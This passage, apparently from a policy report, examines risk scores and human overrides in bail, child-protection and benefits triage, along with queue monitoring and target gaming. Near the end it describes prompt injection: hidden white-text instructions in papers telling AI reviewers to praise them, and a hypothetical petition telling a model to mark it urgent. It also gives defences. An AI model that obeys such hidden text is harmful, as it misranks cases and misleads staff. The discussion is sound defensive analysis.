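The 5% test assumes that somebody has looked at the case and formed a view. If staff act on requests without much checking, the result depends on who makes them. In India's Supreme Court, for example, requests for urgent listing come as lawyers' letters. The table applies the same figures to the average request, with each successful one passing 40 cases:

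| Who asks | Requests that are urgent | Harm saved per move | Harm to the cases passed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, and staff check the file | 50% | 220 | 58 | 162 |
| Only people with lawyers, who ask for every client | 5% | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| The same, but clients are less often urgent | 2% | 47 | 58 | −11 |

A lawyer who asks for every client to be moved up gives the office no information about urgency, so the gain from overriding the ranking disappears. Overrides can then increase total harm, because people who can pay a lawyer are more likely to have savings, which make a wait less damaging. If lawyers asked only for clients in real trouble, total harm would still fall, but each move would push back an urgent applicant who had no lawyer.

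A lawyer can quickly change what happens to a person. *The impact of defense counsel at bail hearings*, by Anwar, Bushway and Engberg, describes a field experiment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that provided a public defender at the initial bail hearing. Judges set money bail less often, and fewer defendants stayed in jail. Defendants who had a public defender were no more likely to miss their next hearing, although rearrests for theft rose in the short term. Roughly half of US counties provide no defence lawyer at this stage.

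An office can offset some of this advantage by having staff look for cases to move instead of waiting for requests. If one in twenty routine-ranked cases is really urgent and each file takes ten minutes to read, a clerk would need a little over three hours, on average, to find one. That is worthwhile if the case would otherwise wait for months, and the search goes faster if she starts with files that are missing key facts.

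### How the Public Safety Assessment works

The largest body of evidence on overrides comes from American bail hearings, where a judge sees a risk score and decides whether an accused person waits for trial at home or in jail. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted one such score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), statewide. India's draft court rules would ban scores of this kind.

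The PSA is a points formula with nine factors, which cover the person's age, current charge and criminal history but not race or gender. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the points for each factor. For the risk of a new arrest, a man of 30 gets one point for a past misdemeanour conviction, one for a past felony conviction, one for a single missed court date in the last two years and two for having served a jail or prison sentence. His five points convert to a score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. A separate sum gives his risk of missing court, also from 1 to 6. A third sum, out of seven points, triggers a flag for violence if it reaches four.

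Local officials, usually including judges, prosecutors and public defenders, draw up a table that turns each combination of scores into recommended release conditions. The same man might therefore be recommended for release without conditions in one county and with monthly check-ins in the next. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (2022), the organisation that supports the tool, tells counties never to put detention or money bail in the table, though some versions have included them.

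A judge can override the recommendation for one person, while the committee can change the table, which changes the recommendation for everyone with the same scores.

### New York and Kentucky

Early studies explain why so many courts adopted scores. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013 and simulated letting it choose whom to release. Nobody knows how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so the researchers compared lenient judges with stricter ones. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the model hypothetically jail the riskiest until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. Then they compared the outcomes with those of the stricter judges. In the simulation, the model could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more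 people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without more missed dates. A later analysis by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, reported by Courthouse News, estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

A simulation like this assumes that judges follow the model's recommendations. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score and made release without money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but left judges free to depart from that default. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied the law's effects using records of more than a million cases. If judges had followed the recommendations, 90% of defendants would have been released at once without paying, but only 29% were. Judges changed how they set bail at first, then gradually returned to their old habits. Releases, missed court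 dates and new crimes all rose only slightly.

*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the default recommendation of release for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar White defendants. A score that ignored race therefore didn't produce equal treatment, because judges could reintroduce a racial gap through their overrides.

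Recommendations nevertheless affected decisions independently of the scores. In a later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used the fact that Kentucky judges could already see risk scores before June 2011, when they began to receive recommendations for scores below a cutoff. Lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, although they added no information about the defendant's risk. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge, who can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime.

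The same incentive exists in a benefits office. A clerk who leaves a case where the software put it can blame the software if the claimant loses her home, but if he moves a case and turns out to be wrong, the mistake is his. So he will tend to leave cases alone even when the 5% test favours moving them.

### Judges who improve on the score and judges who don't

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is the most informative study of individual overrides. It covers a large mid-Atlantic city that used its own locally tested score. Judges there overrode 18% of recommendations. They overrode about 12% of the recommendations to release and more than half of those to detain.

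To judge whether the overrides helped, the economists compared each judge with the score at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of them miss court or are arrested again. If releasing the 80 with the lowest scores would have led to 12 such failures, her overrides made things worse. The method doesn't penalise a judge for being lenient, because the number released is the same and only the choice of defendants differs. As in New York, the economists had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, which they did by comparing judges who received similar defendants more or less at random.

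On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the score would have done, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of all judges would have done at least as well by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

The two groups of judges had similar experience and politics, and overrode the score at similar rates for defendants with similar records. But the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also seem to have made better use of facts that the score left out. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

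Public pressure doesn't seem to make overrides better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. An office that publicly blames staff for bad overrides may discourage good ones too.

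### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA in a randomised trial, which gives stronger evidence than comparing judges. From mid-2017 until the end of 2019, the court officers who set bail saw the score and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of hearings. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results.

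The officers' decisions moved towards the recommendations. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, they released 45% without money bail when they had the PSA, compared with 58% when they didn't. Having the PSA made no significant difference to the share of people arrested again (28% with it, 27% without), missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

Danser and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The score separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in Dane County, and bail itself may not have deterred much misbehaviour. They estimate that the bail decision would have changed the behaviour of only about 5% of people. Reordering a queue can also have little effect on outcomes. In the LungIMPACT trial, faster X-ray reports did not lead to significantly faster diagnosis.

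A newer analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), uses interim data on 1,891 first arrests to compare the judge alone, the judge with the PSA, and the PSA alone. The judge's decisions differed from the PSA's recommendation in 30% of cases without the PSA and 24% with it, but the judge did not become significantly more accurate. Following the PSA every time would have led to more unnecessary money bail than the judge's own decisions did. A language model that the researchers tried in the judge's place also did worse than the judge, though models have improved a great deal since.

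These results seem to contradict those from the mid-Atlantic city, where the score did better than nine judges in ten. They differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant and compared how well the judges and the score ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations as they stood, which were stricter than the judge's decisions. A tool can rank people well and still recommend jail for too many of them. The scores also differed in quality, since the mid-Atlantic city had built and updated its own.

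A hospital or benefits office should compare staff and software when both mark the same number of cases as urgent. If nurses mark 20 patients in 100 as urgent and the software marks 35, the software will miss fewer urgent cases even if it ranks patients no better than the nurses.

### Child-protection hotlines

Studies of overrides are more encouraging for staff who answer reports of child abuse than for bail judges. These staff also do work that is closer to triage, because they can't investigate every report and have to choose, often within minutes, which families to visit.

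In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused the screening software to show some staff the wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff did not know about the fault, but they had information about the family that made some scores look odd.

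*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial involving 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to review new reports. For half of the families, chosen at random, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. The score summarised the family's history with the agency and left out the allegation in the new report. Staff did not have to consult or follow it.

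In the paper's February 2026 version, hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children whose teams had the score. The teams investigated about the same share of families as before, roughly 30%, and did not investigate more of those with high scores. They made better choices about which families to investigate at each score level. The researchers' analysis of the teams' notes suggests this was because staff who had the history summarised for them paid more attention to who had custody, to the other children in the home and to what had changed since earlier reports. Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases.

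Some results are less certain than the drop in injuries. The main hospital results cover only children referred in the trial's first year. The researchers had not specified this restriction in advance, but the results also hold for the full sample. Teams with the score investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, but Black children made up only 4% of the sample. Gaps in harm between groups halved, but this change could be due to chance.

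Grimon and Mills also asked whether the agency should have forced staff to investigate every child with a high score. Among children with a score of 20 whom staff did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when staff could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could. Staff who were free to depart from the score had already found most of the children whom a mandatory rule would have caught, so the rule would have added investigations for little gain.

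Other agencies have had different results. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors there did respond to high scores. Children at highest predicted risk received more services and foster placements, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The study found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied about 130,000 records from a western US county where, because of a technical limit, teams could see a score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Morning teams investigated fewer low-risk families, but the effect was small and faded, much as it had among Kentucky's judges. Vaithianathan led the development of the Colorado tool, so independent replications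 would be useful.

### Ben Green's objection

Many governments rely on human oversight to make an algorithm acceptable. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes it as the safeguard American policymakers now choose by default. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, thinks rules requiring this oversight often make matters worse.

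Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 40 policies of this kind. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to the software's mistakes and override its correct outputs. The policies also let an agency defend a faulty tool by pointing to the employee who has the last word. That employee gets the blame when something goes wrong, rather than the people who chose the tool. Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and that the proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the tool.

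The bail studies support much of this. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city made things worse by using their discretion, and overrides in Kentucky brought racial differences back. Bail hearings in the mid-Atlantic city generally last less than five minutes, and the judge has usually decided before they start. Green made a similar point about Google's reviews of suspended email accounts, noting that the reviewers had many cases and little time (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

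The Colorado trial is the best evidence against a general version of his claim. Staff with the score did better than staff without it, and probably better than the score would have done alone. But they worked in conditions that most oversight policies don't require. They had the new allegation, which they knew the score left out. They discussed each family as a group, and a quarter of their discussions lasted at least fifteen minutes. Managers had also trained them with examples in which following the score would be wrong.

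A clerk who sees a name, a category and a button marked "approve" has none of these advantages. If a rule gives her the final decision on 300 cases a day, she has about a minute and a half for each, and Green's criticism applies in full. An office that wants to rely on her should first test whether she can spot errors. It could put 50 cases with known mistakes among her ordinary work and count how many she moves, while a colleague makes sure none of the 50 waits too long.

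A drawback of Green's proposal is that an agency will keep its old order until it proves its oversight works, and first come, first served does a great deal of harm in a busy queue. The agency can shorten the delay by testing staff and software together during silent running, when mistakes don't affect anyone's place.

### Rules for using an override

Anyone who moves a case should choose a reason from a short list and add a sentence explaining what the score left out. The office can then find out which reasons are good. In the mid-Atlantic city, the weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct, and a record of reasons would have exposed that. The same record should include reasons for refusing a request to move a case. Otherwise the safe choice for a clerk is to leave the case where it is, and the record will contain only the mistakes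 of people who moved cases.

**Limits on override rates.** Some managers would cap the share of cases that staff may move. In the single officer's queue, the tool with 80% sensitivity misplaces 12 cases in 100, and four of those are urgent cases it missed. Staff can't be certain which four. If one in four of the cases they move up is urgent, they need 16 moves to find all four. All 16 moves are justified, because a 25% chance of urgency is far above the 5% threshold. A cap of 5% of cases would stop staff after five moves, when they would have found one or two of the urgent cases.

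A cap would also fail to separate good judgement from bad, since the better and worse judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode the score about equally often. Checking what happened to the cases each person moved is more useful. If two clerks each move up 40 cases, and 12 of the first clerk's prove urgent but only two of the second's, the first is finding people whom the score missed, while the second would have done as well by picking at random. The office can then retrain the second clerk or have somebody check his moves, without restricting the first. An unusually high override rate across the whole office is a reason to check the tool.

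**Second sign-off.** Requiring a supervisor's approval for every override slows down the urgent cases most. The harm from a mistake depends on whether the case moves up or down, so the approval rule should too. In the officer's queue, moving a flagged case down adds about 90 units of harm if the case is urgent and saves only two or three if it is routine. She should be about 97% sure a case is routine before moving it down, and a second opinion is worth the wait. Moving a case up to the head of the routine group needs no approval, but moving it ahead of flagged cases does. If the supervisor hasn't answered by the end of the next working day, the move up should stand.

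Supervisors bring their own bias to approving overrides. In the mid-Atlantic city, the officers who prepare reports for the judge need a supervisor's approval to recommend departing from the score. They do so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to treat the defendant more harshly. A supervisor whom the public would blame for a release but not for an unnecessary detention has good reason to approve harsher recommendations and reject more lenient ones. The office should compare approval rates for the two.

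**Hiding the score at first.** Staff who see a score before they read the file may fit their judgement to it, and two opinions are more useful when they are independent. Software could ask the nurse or clerk for a category, then show its own and let them revise their choice. The Colorado teams worked in roughly this order, with a colleague reading the whole allegation aloud before anyone looked up the score. None of these studies directly compared showing the score first with showing it later, so the benefit is plausible but unproven. Staff should still see the score before the final decision, since the Colorado teams seem to have gained from discussing it.

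The drawback is that somebody has to read every file, which is often the work the software was meant to save. For the single officer, ten extra minutes on a case that takes a day is about 2% more work, enough to raise the average wait from 9 days to 11.5. An office can instead hide the score in one case in twenty, chosen at random, and do the extra reading only for those. That takes about eight hours per 1,000 cases instead of 167. The office would regularly see what a sample of staff judgments looks like before the software has influenced them, and a senior colleague should first read the cases where staff and software disagree.

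## Monitoring the queue and repairing mistakes

Staff overrides fix mistakes only in the cases people happen to look at. Other mistakes stay hidden until somebody checks the whole queue. A tool can also get worse after launch. If a clinic changes its referral form, software that used to miss one urgent case in five may start missing two in five without producing an error message.

### Five figures to check every week

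One person should read these figures every week and have the authority to act on them.

| Figure | Bad reading | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Longest wait in each class | A routine case has passed the maximum wait, or a flagged case has waited for weeks | Take those cases next, then check whether arrivals exceed capacity |
| Urgent cases found late | A random sample of unflagged files contains more urgent cases than usual | Move them up and look for what they have in common |
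| Urgent waits by group | One group's urgent cases have waited longer for three months | Read more of that group's unflagged files and correct the tool's inputs |
| Overrides, up and down | Moves up double, moves down rise before a reporting date, or both nearly stop | Check how many of the moved cases were really urgent |
| Backlog at the next stage | It grows while the first queue shrinks | Move staff to the next stage |

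Any measure of the longest wait has to include cases that are still open. Offices often report the average wait for finished cases, which falls if staff leave the oldest cases open.

Complaints are a poor way to count urgent cases found late, because they come mostly from people who know how to complain. Checking a random sample of unflagged cases avoids this. Suppose an office receives several hundred cases a week, a fifth of them urgent, and its tool flags 80% of urgent cases and 10% of routine ones. About one in nineteen unflagged cases is then urgent, so a clerk who reads a random 50 of them should find two or three urgent ones.

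A small group's average wait varies a lot from week to week. If a group has ten urgent cases a week, one case that the triage misses and that waits ten extra days raises that week's average by a day. The office should therefore assess each group's waits on three months of data.

If overrides fall to almost nothing, the tool may have improved, or staff may have stopped checking it. The sample of unflagged files helps to show which.

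### Targets that reward easy cases

Staff under pressure tend to pick easy work even without a target. In *Task Selection and Workload*, KC, Staats and colleagues (2017) used two years of records from an American emergency department, about 90,000 visits, to see which patient each doctor took next. For each extra patient a doctor already had, the odds of choosing an easy patient next rose by 18%. If a doctor with four patients picks an easy one 18% of the time, the same doctor with eight would do so about 30% of the time.

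Doctors who choose easy patients look productive on a busy shift because those patients leave sooner. But the half of the doctors who most favoured easy patients took 5.6% longer over comparable patients. KC and colleagues suggest that doctors who avoid hard cases learn less. Slower doctors may also choose easy patients because they are struggling to keep up. The 2020 journal version of *Task Selection and Workload* uses six years of data and finds that doctors who favoured easy patients achieved less after adjusting for the complexity of their work.

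Harvard has since found one of the paper's four authors, Francesca Gino, responsible for research misconduct in other studies, a finding she disputes. On Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators report who handled their data, the other three say she did not help collect the hospital data. But she ran the laboratory experiment in the same paper, so it is safer to rely on the hospital results alone.

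A target for cases closed strengthens this habit, and software trained to maximise closures will show the same pattern. An office can instead credit staff with the hours each type of case usually takes, so that four two-hour claims count as much as sixteen half-hour ones. The hours should come from past records, because staff who estimate their own hours will be tempted to exaggerate.

An office can meet a waiting-time target by changing what it counts. The US Social Security Administration says it cut the average wait on its national phone line from 42 minutes in fiscal 2024 to under seven in April 2026 (NTD, *Social Security Cuts Phone Wait Times From 42 Minutes to 7 Minutes*, 2026). GovCIO Media & Research's *SSA Cuts Wait Times, Claims Backlog Through Tech Modernization* describes a letter to Congress in which the agency reported a drop from 34 minutes to eight.

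About three-quarters of callers who want to speak to someone choose a callback. Romig and O'Connor (2026) point out in *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage* that these callers typically wait over an hour, but the Social Security Administration records their wait as zero. If a quarter of callers hold for 28 minutes and the rest wait an hour for a callback, the reported average is seven minutes and the real one is 52. The reported average also leaves out people who never got through. The agency's inspector general counted 25 million of them in 2025.

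Some of the improvement was real, because the agency moved 1,000 field office staff to the phones in July 2025 and more later. That left fewer people to process claims and see visitors. A better measure would start when a person first asks for help, stop when they get it, and separately count those who gave up.

### Applicants who learn the right words

Once applicants know which words raise a score, some will use them whether or not they apply. In the single officer's queue, the tool with 80% sensitivity flags 24 cases in 100. If 30 of the unflagged routine applicants start using those words, the tool flags 54, and the wait for unflagged cases rises from 11.5 days to 17.5. Urgent applicants whom the tool misses, who may be the ones with nobody to advise them, then wait six days longer.

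An applicant who adds a true diagnosis after reading the agency's notice is not gaming the system. The office can tell honest additions from gaming by checking a sample of cases that contain a popular phrase. If the phrase becomes three times as common and the share of those cases that are urgent falls by two-thirds, the phrase no longer helps identify urgent cases, and the office should ask for a document instead.

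A language model can also be manipulated, because it may follow instructions in the text it is supposed to assess. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research papers contained hidden instructions, some in white text, telling AI reviewers to praise them. A lawyer could hide a similar instruction in a petition, telling the model to mark it urgent, and a clerk looking at the page would not see the instruction.

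The best protection is to have the model only extract facts, such as a diagnosis or a hearing date, and let a fixed rule assign the category. A hidden order to "mark this urgent" has no effect on that rule, but hidden false facts could still change the result. The office can catch many of those by comparing the text in the file with the text visible on the printed page. If a lawyer has hidden text, the office should sanction the lawyer and rank the client's case by the true facts.

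### Models that learn from their own rankings

In the 1990s, American researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, where prompt treatment saved many of them. If a hospital had used the model to decide who could wait, it would have delayed treatment for patients who urgently needed it.

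Retraining a triage model on records shaped by its own decisions can reverse a correct ordering. Suppose 20% of patients with condition A come to harm if they wait and 5% if a doctor sees them at once, while 10% of patients with condition B come to harm if they wait. The first model correctly puts A ahead of B. A year later, the records show harm rates of 5% for A, whose patients were seen at once, and 10% for B, whose patients waited. A model retrained on these records puts B first, and A's harm rate goes back up to 20%.

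In the US disability fast track, flagged claims finish quickly partly because examiners start them first. A model refitted to recent decision times may therefore give too much weight to the words that got those claims flagged.

The office should store each case's score, place in the queue and days waited, so that analysts can estimate what would have happened after a longer wait. Where the office draws lots between nearly equal cases, analysts can also fairly compare those that waited longer with those that were handled sooner, because chance decided the order. Before a retrained model replaces the old one, staff should read a sample of the cases that the new model would move down the queue.

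### Where the disability backlog went

A shrinking queue may mean people are getting decisions, or that they are now waiting somewhere else. The table compares figures from the Social Security Administration, reported by NTD, with outside analyses. The application and approval figures come from the Urban Institute, a research centre, as reported by Fortune (2026) and FA Magazine (2025). The figures for hearings and staff come from Romig and O'Connor.

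| Figure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Initial claims pending | 1.27 million (June 2024) | 853,000 (May 2026) |
| Appeals awaiting a hearing | About 271,000 (January 2025) | About 344,000 (February 2026) |
| Share of initial claims approved | 38.6% (fiscal 2024) | 36% (fiscal 2025) |
| New claims, first half of the year | 2024 level | 7% lower in 2025 |
| Agency staff | January 2025 level | 13% lower in January 2026 |

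The number of initial claims pending has fallen, and advocates for claimants don't dispute this, according to Axios' *Trump's Social Security shakeup is hurting the disabled and poor, advocates say* (2025). But the agency told the Washington Examiner in March 2026 that 830,000 were pending, which suggests the fall may have stalled.

Some of the backlog moved to the appeals stage. The Urban Institute found that first decisions rose by 150,000 in fiscal 2025 while approvals stayed at about 812,000, so nearly all the extra decisions were refusals. More than a third of refused applicants appeal, which suggests at least 50,000 more appeals. The claims left in a long queue may have been weaker than average, so the refusals were not necessarily wrong.

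The growth in hearings equals a little over a sixth of the fall in initial claims, so most of the backlog did not move to hearings. This comparison leaves out reconsideration, the step between a first refusal and a hearing, where other claimants may be waiting.

New claims also fell, by 7%. If that fall lasted a whole year, there would be roughly 150,000 fewer claims, which would shrink the backlog about as much as the extra decisions did. The government had not formally changed the eligibility rules. *In the Last Year, It's Gotten a Lot Worse*, a study of barriers to disability benefits, describes the fall as a possible result of longer waits and office closures.

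Better job prospects are another possible reason. *Explaining the Historical Rise and Recent Decline in Social Security Disability Insurance* (Deshpande, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) finds that better job prospects explain much of the longer decline in disability rolls, especially among less-skilled men. But according to NBER's *Accounting for the Rise and Fall of Disability Insurance Enrollment*, the study's data end in 2022, so it can't explain a sudden drop in 2025.

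A new queue may be forming of people waiting for an appointment to apply for Social Security benefits. *Social Security Wait Times Surge* (2026), a blog post by the law firm Midwest Disability, cites a Newsweek report that the Social Security Administration now schedules 64.6% of initial claims within 30 days, down from 78.1% a year earlier. People still waiting for an appointment may not yet count as pending claims.

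SSA, however, reports that the average wait for a hearing is at an all-time low, and it expects judges to finish 25,000 more cases in fiscal 2026 than the year before. If the average covers finished cases, it can fall while the backlog grows, and people who appeal now may wait longer than the average suggests. The extra 25,000 cases would slow the backlog's growth by roughly a third if appeals kept arriving at the same rate. Outsiders can't easily check this because the agency stopped publishing detailed monthly hearing data in September 2025.

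The agency could resolve much of this by tracking people through the whole process instead of measuring each stage separately. For everyone who first asks about benefits in a given week, it could report how many have a final decision after three, six, twelve and twenty-four months, and how many gave up. Moving claimants from one queue to another would not improve those figures.

### Giving back lost waiting time

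Correcting the score for new cases doesn't help people who have already lost months because an office put them in the wrong place in the queue. The US kidney transplant system has carried out the largest repair of such losses.

American patients usually start building up waiting time for a kidney when they begin dialysis or when a blood-based estimate of their kidney function falls to 20 or below. From 1999, a widely used formula raised the estimate for Black patients by 21%. A Black patient who would otherwise have scored 18 therefore scored about 22 and could not yet start building up time. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list, banned such formulas in July 2022.

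From January 2023, hospitals had a year to search their lists for Black patients whose old kidney-function results were above 20 with the race adjustment and at or below 20 without it. Each patient's waiting time was backdated to the earliest test that showed this, even if that test came before they joined the list. Poff (2022), in *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate*, explains that the committees in charge rejected a flat credit because the loss varied so much from person to person. They had planned to make the search voluntary, but they required it in response to public comments. A 29-year-old Philadelphia patient described in WHYY's *A biased test kept thousands of Black people from getting a kidney* had her waiting time dated from 2015 instead of 2019.

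By June 2025, hospitals had obtained waiting-time credit for 21,119 patients, with a median credit of 1.7 years (HealthDay, 2026). *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that 7,484 of these patients had received a kidney. The rate of transplants to Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the credit policy began.

Nobody lost earned waiting time, but OPTN's *For patients* acknowledges that credited patients may move ahead of others with less time, including Black patients who got no credit. About 31% of the patients studied were Black, so with a fixed number of kidneys, the gain would have meant about 2.4 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings for everyone else. Researchers found no significant change for other patients, probably in part because the total number of transplants was rising. This average result is reassuring,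 but some individuals must still have waited longer for a particular kidney.

Fewer than one in three Black candidates received waiting-time credit. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) followed 274 patients whom a Chicago centre checked. The centre obtained credit for 109 but could find no old test results for 104. A patient who had never seen a doctor before his kidneys failed could not prove when they had started to fail. Of the rest, 26 already had a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died.

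In 2025 a committee proposed requiring hospitals to record where they search for old results and to tell patients the outcome within ten business days of receiving it (Poff, 2025, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*). Better searching would help, but waiting-time credit can come too late. According to a lawsuit described by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, three hospitals had already removed one man from their lists as too ill for surgery when he learned that he was owed four years of credit.

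A benefits office can make such repairs much easier by saving the facts and the score for every case. If it finds a fault, it can then rescore every open claim overnight without asking claimants for their evidence again. Suppose it ranked Denise's spinal claim as routine on 1 March and discovers the mistake on 1 June. She should join the urgent group with her March date, so that her three months of waiting count and she is placed ahead of urgent claims that arrived after hers.

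Correcting a large number of mistakes takes extra staff time. In an office that completes 100 claims a week, putting 60 wrongly ranked claims first delays the routine ones by about three working days. Putting 600 first would delay them by six weeks. In that case, the office should pay for overtime and start with the people closest to a loss that money can't repair.

### When to suspend the system, and what to do instead

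An office should decide before launch what would make it suspend the tool, because staff may try to explain away a failure once it has happened. In the weekly sample of 50 unflagged files, a clerk normally finds two or three urgent cases. If the office suspends the tool whenever she finds eight or more, it will suspend a working tool by chance about once every four or five years. If a fault made the flags random, she would find ten on average, and the office would have about a four-in-five chance of suspending the tool in the first week.

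The office should also pause the tool if the share of cases it flags, normally 24%, stays outside a range such as 18% to 30% for a week. A new form or a popular phrase may have changed the inputs. A single tragedy is a reason to look for similar cases the same day, but not always a reason to suspend the tool, because even a working tool misses some urgent cases.

While the system is off, staff need an ordering rule that they can apply by hand:

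1. Take cases with an imminent deadline or a fact on a short published list, such as an eviction date or a terminal diagnosis, earliest deadline first.
2. Take cases that the tool flagged before the fault began. If nobody knows when it began, have staff check those flags first.
3. Take any case that has passed the maximum wait.
4. Take everything else in order of original arrival.

This rule is worse than a good tool but better than going back to arrival order alone. In the single officer's queue, a list that identified only 40% of urgent cases, with no false alarms, would prevent about half as much harm as the working tool. Staff should practise the rule for a day every few months, because a clerk who has only followed the software's list may not know where to find an eviction date in the file.
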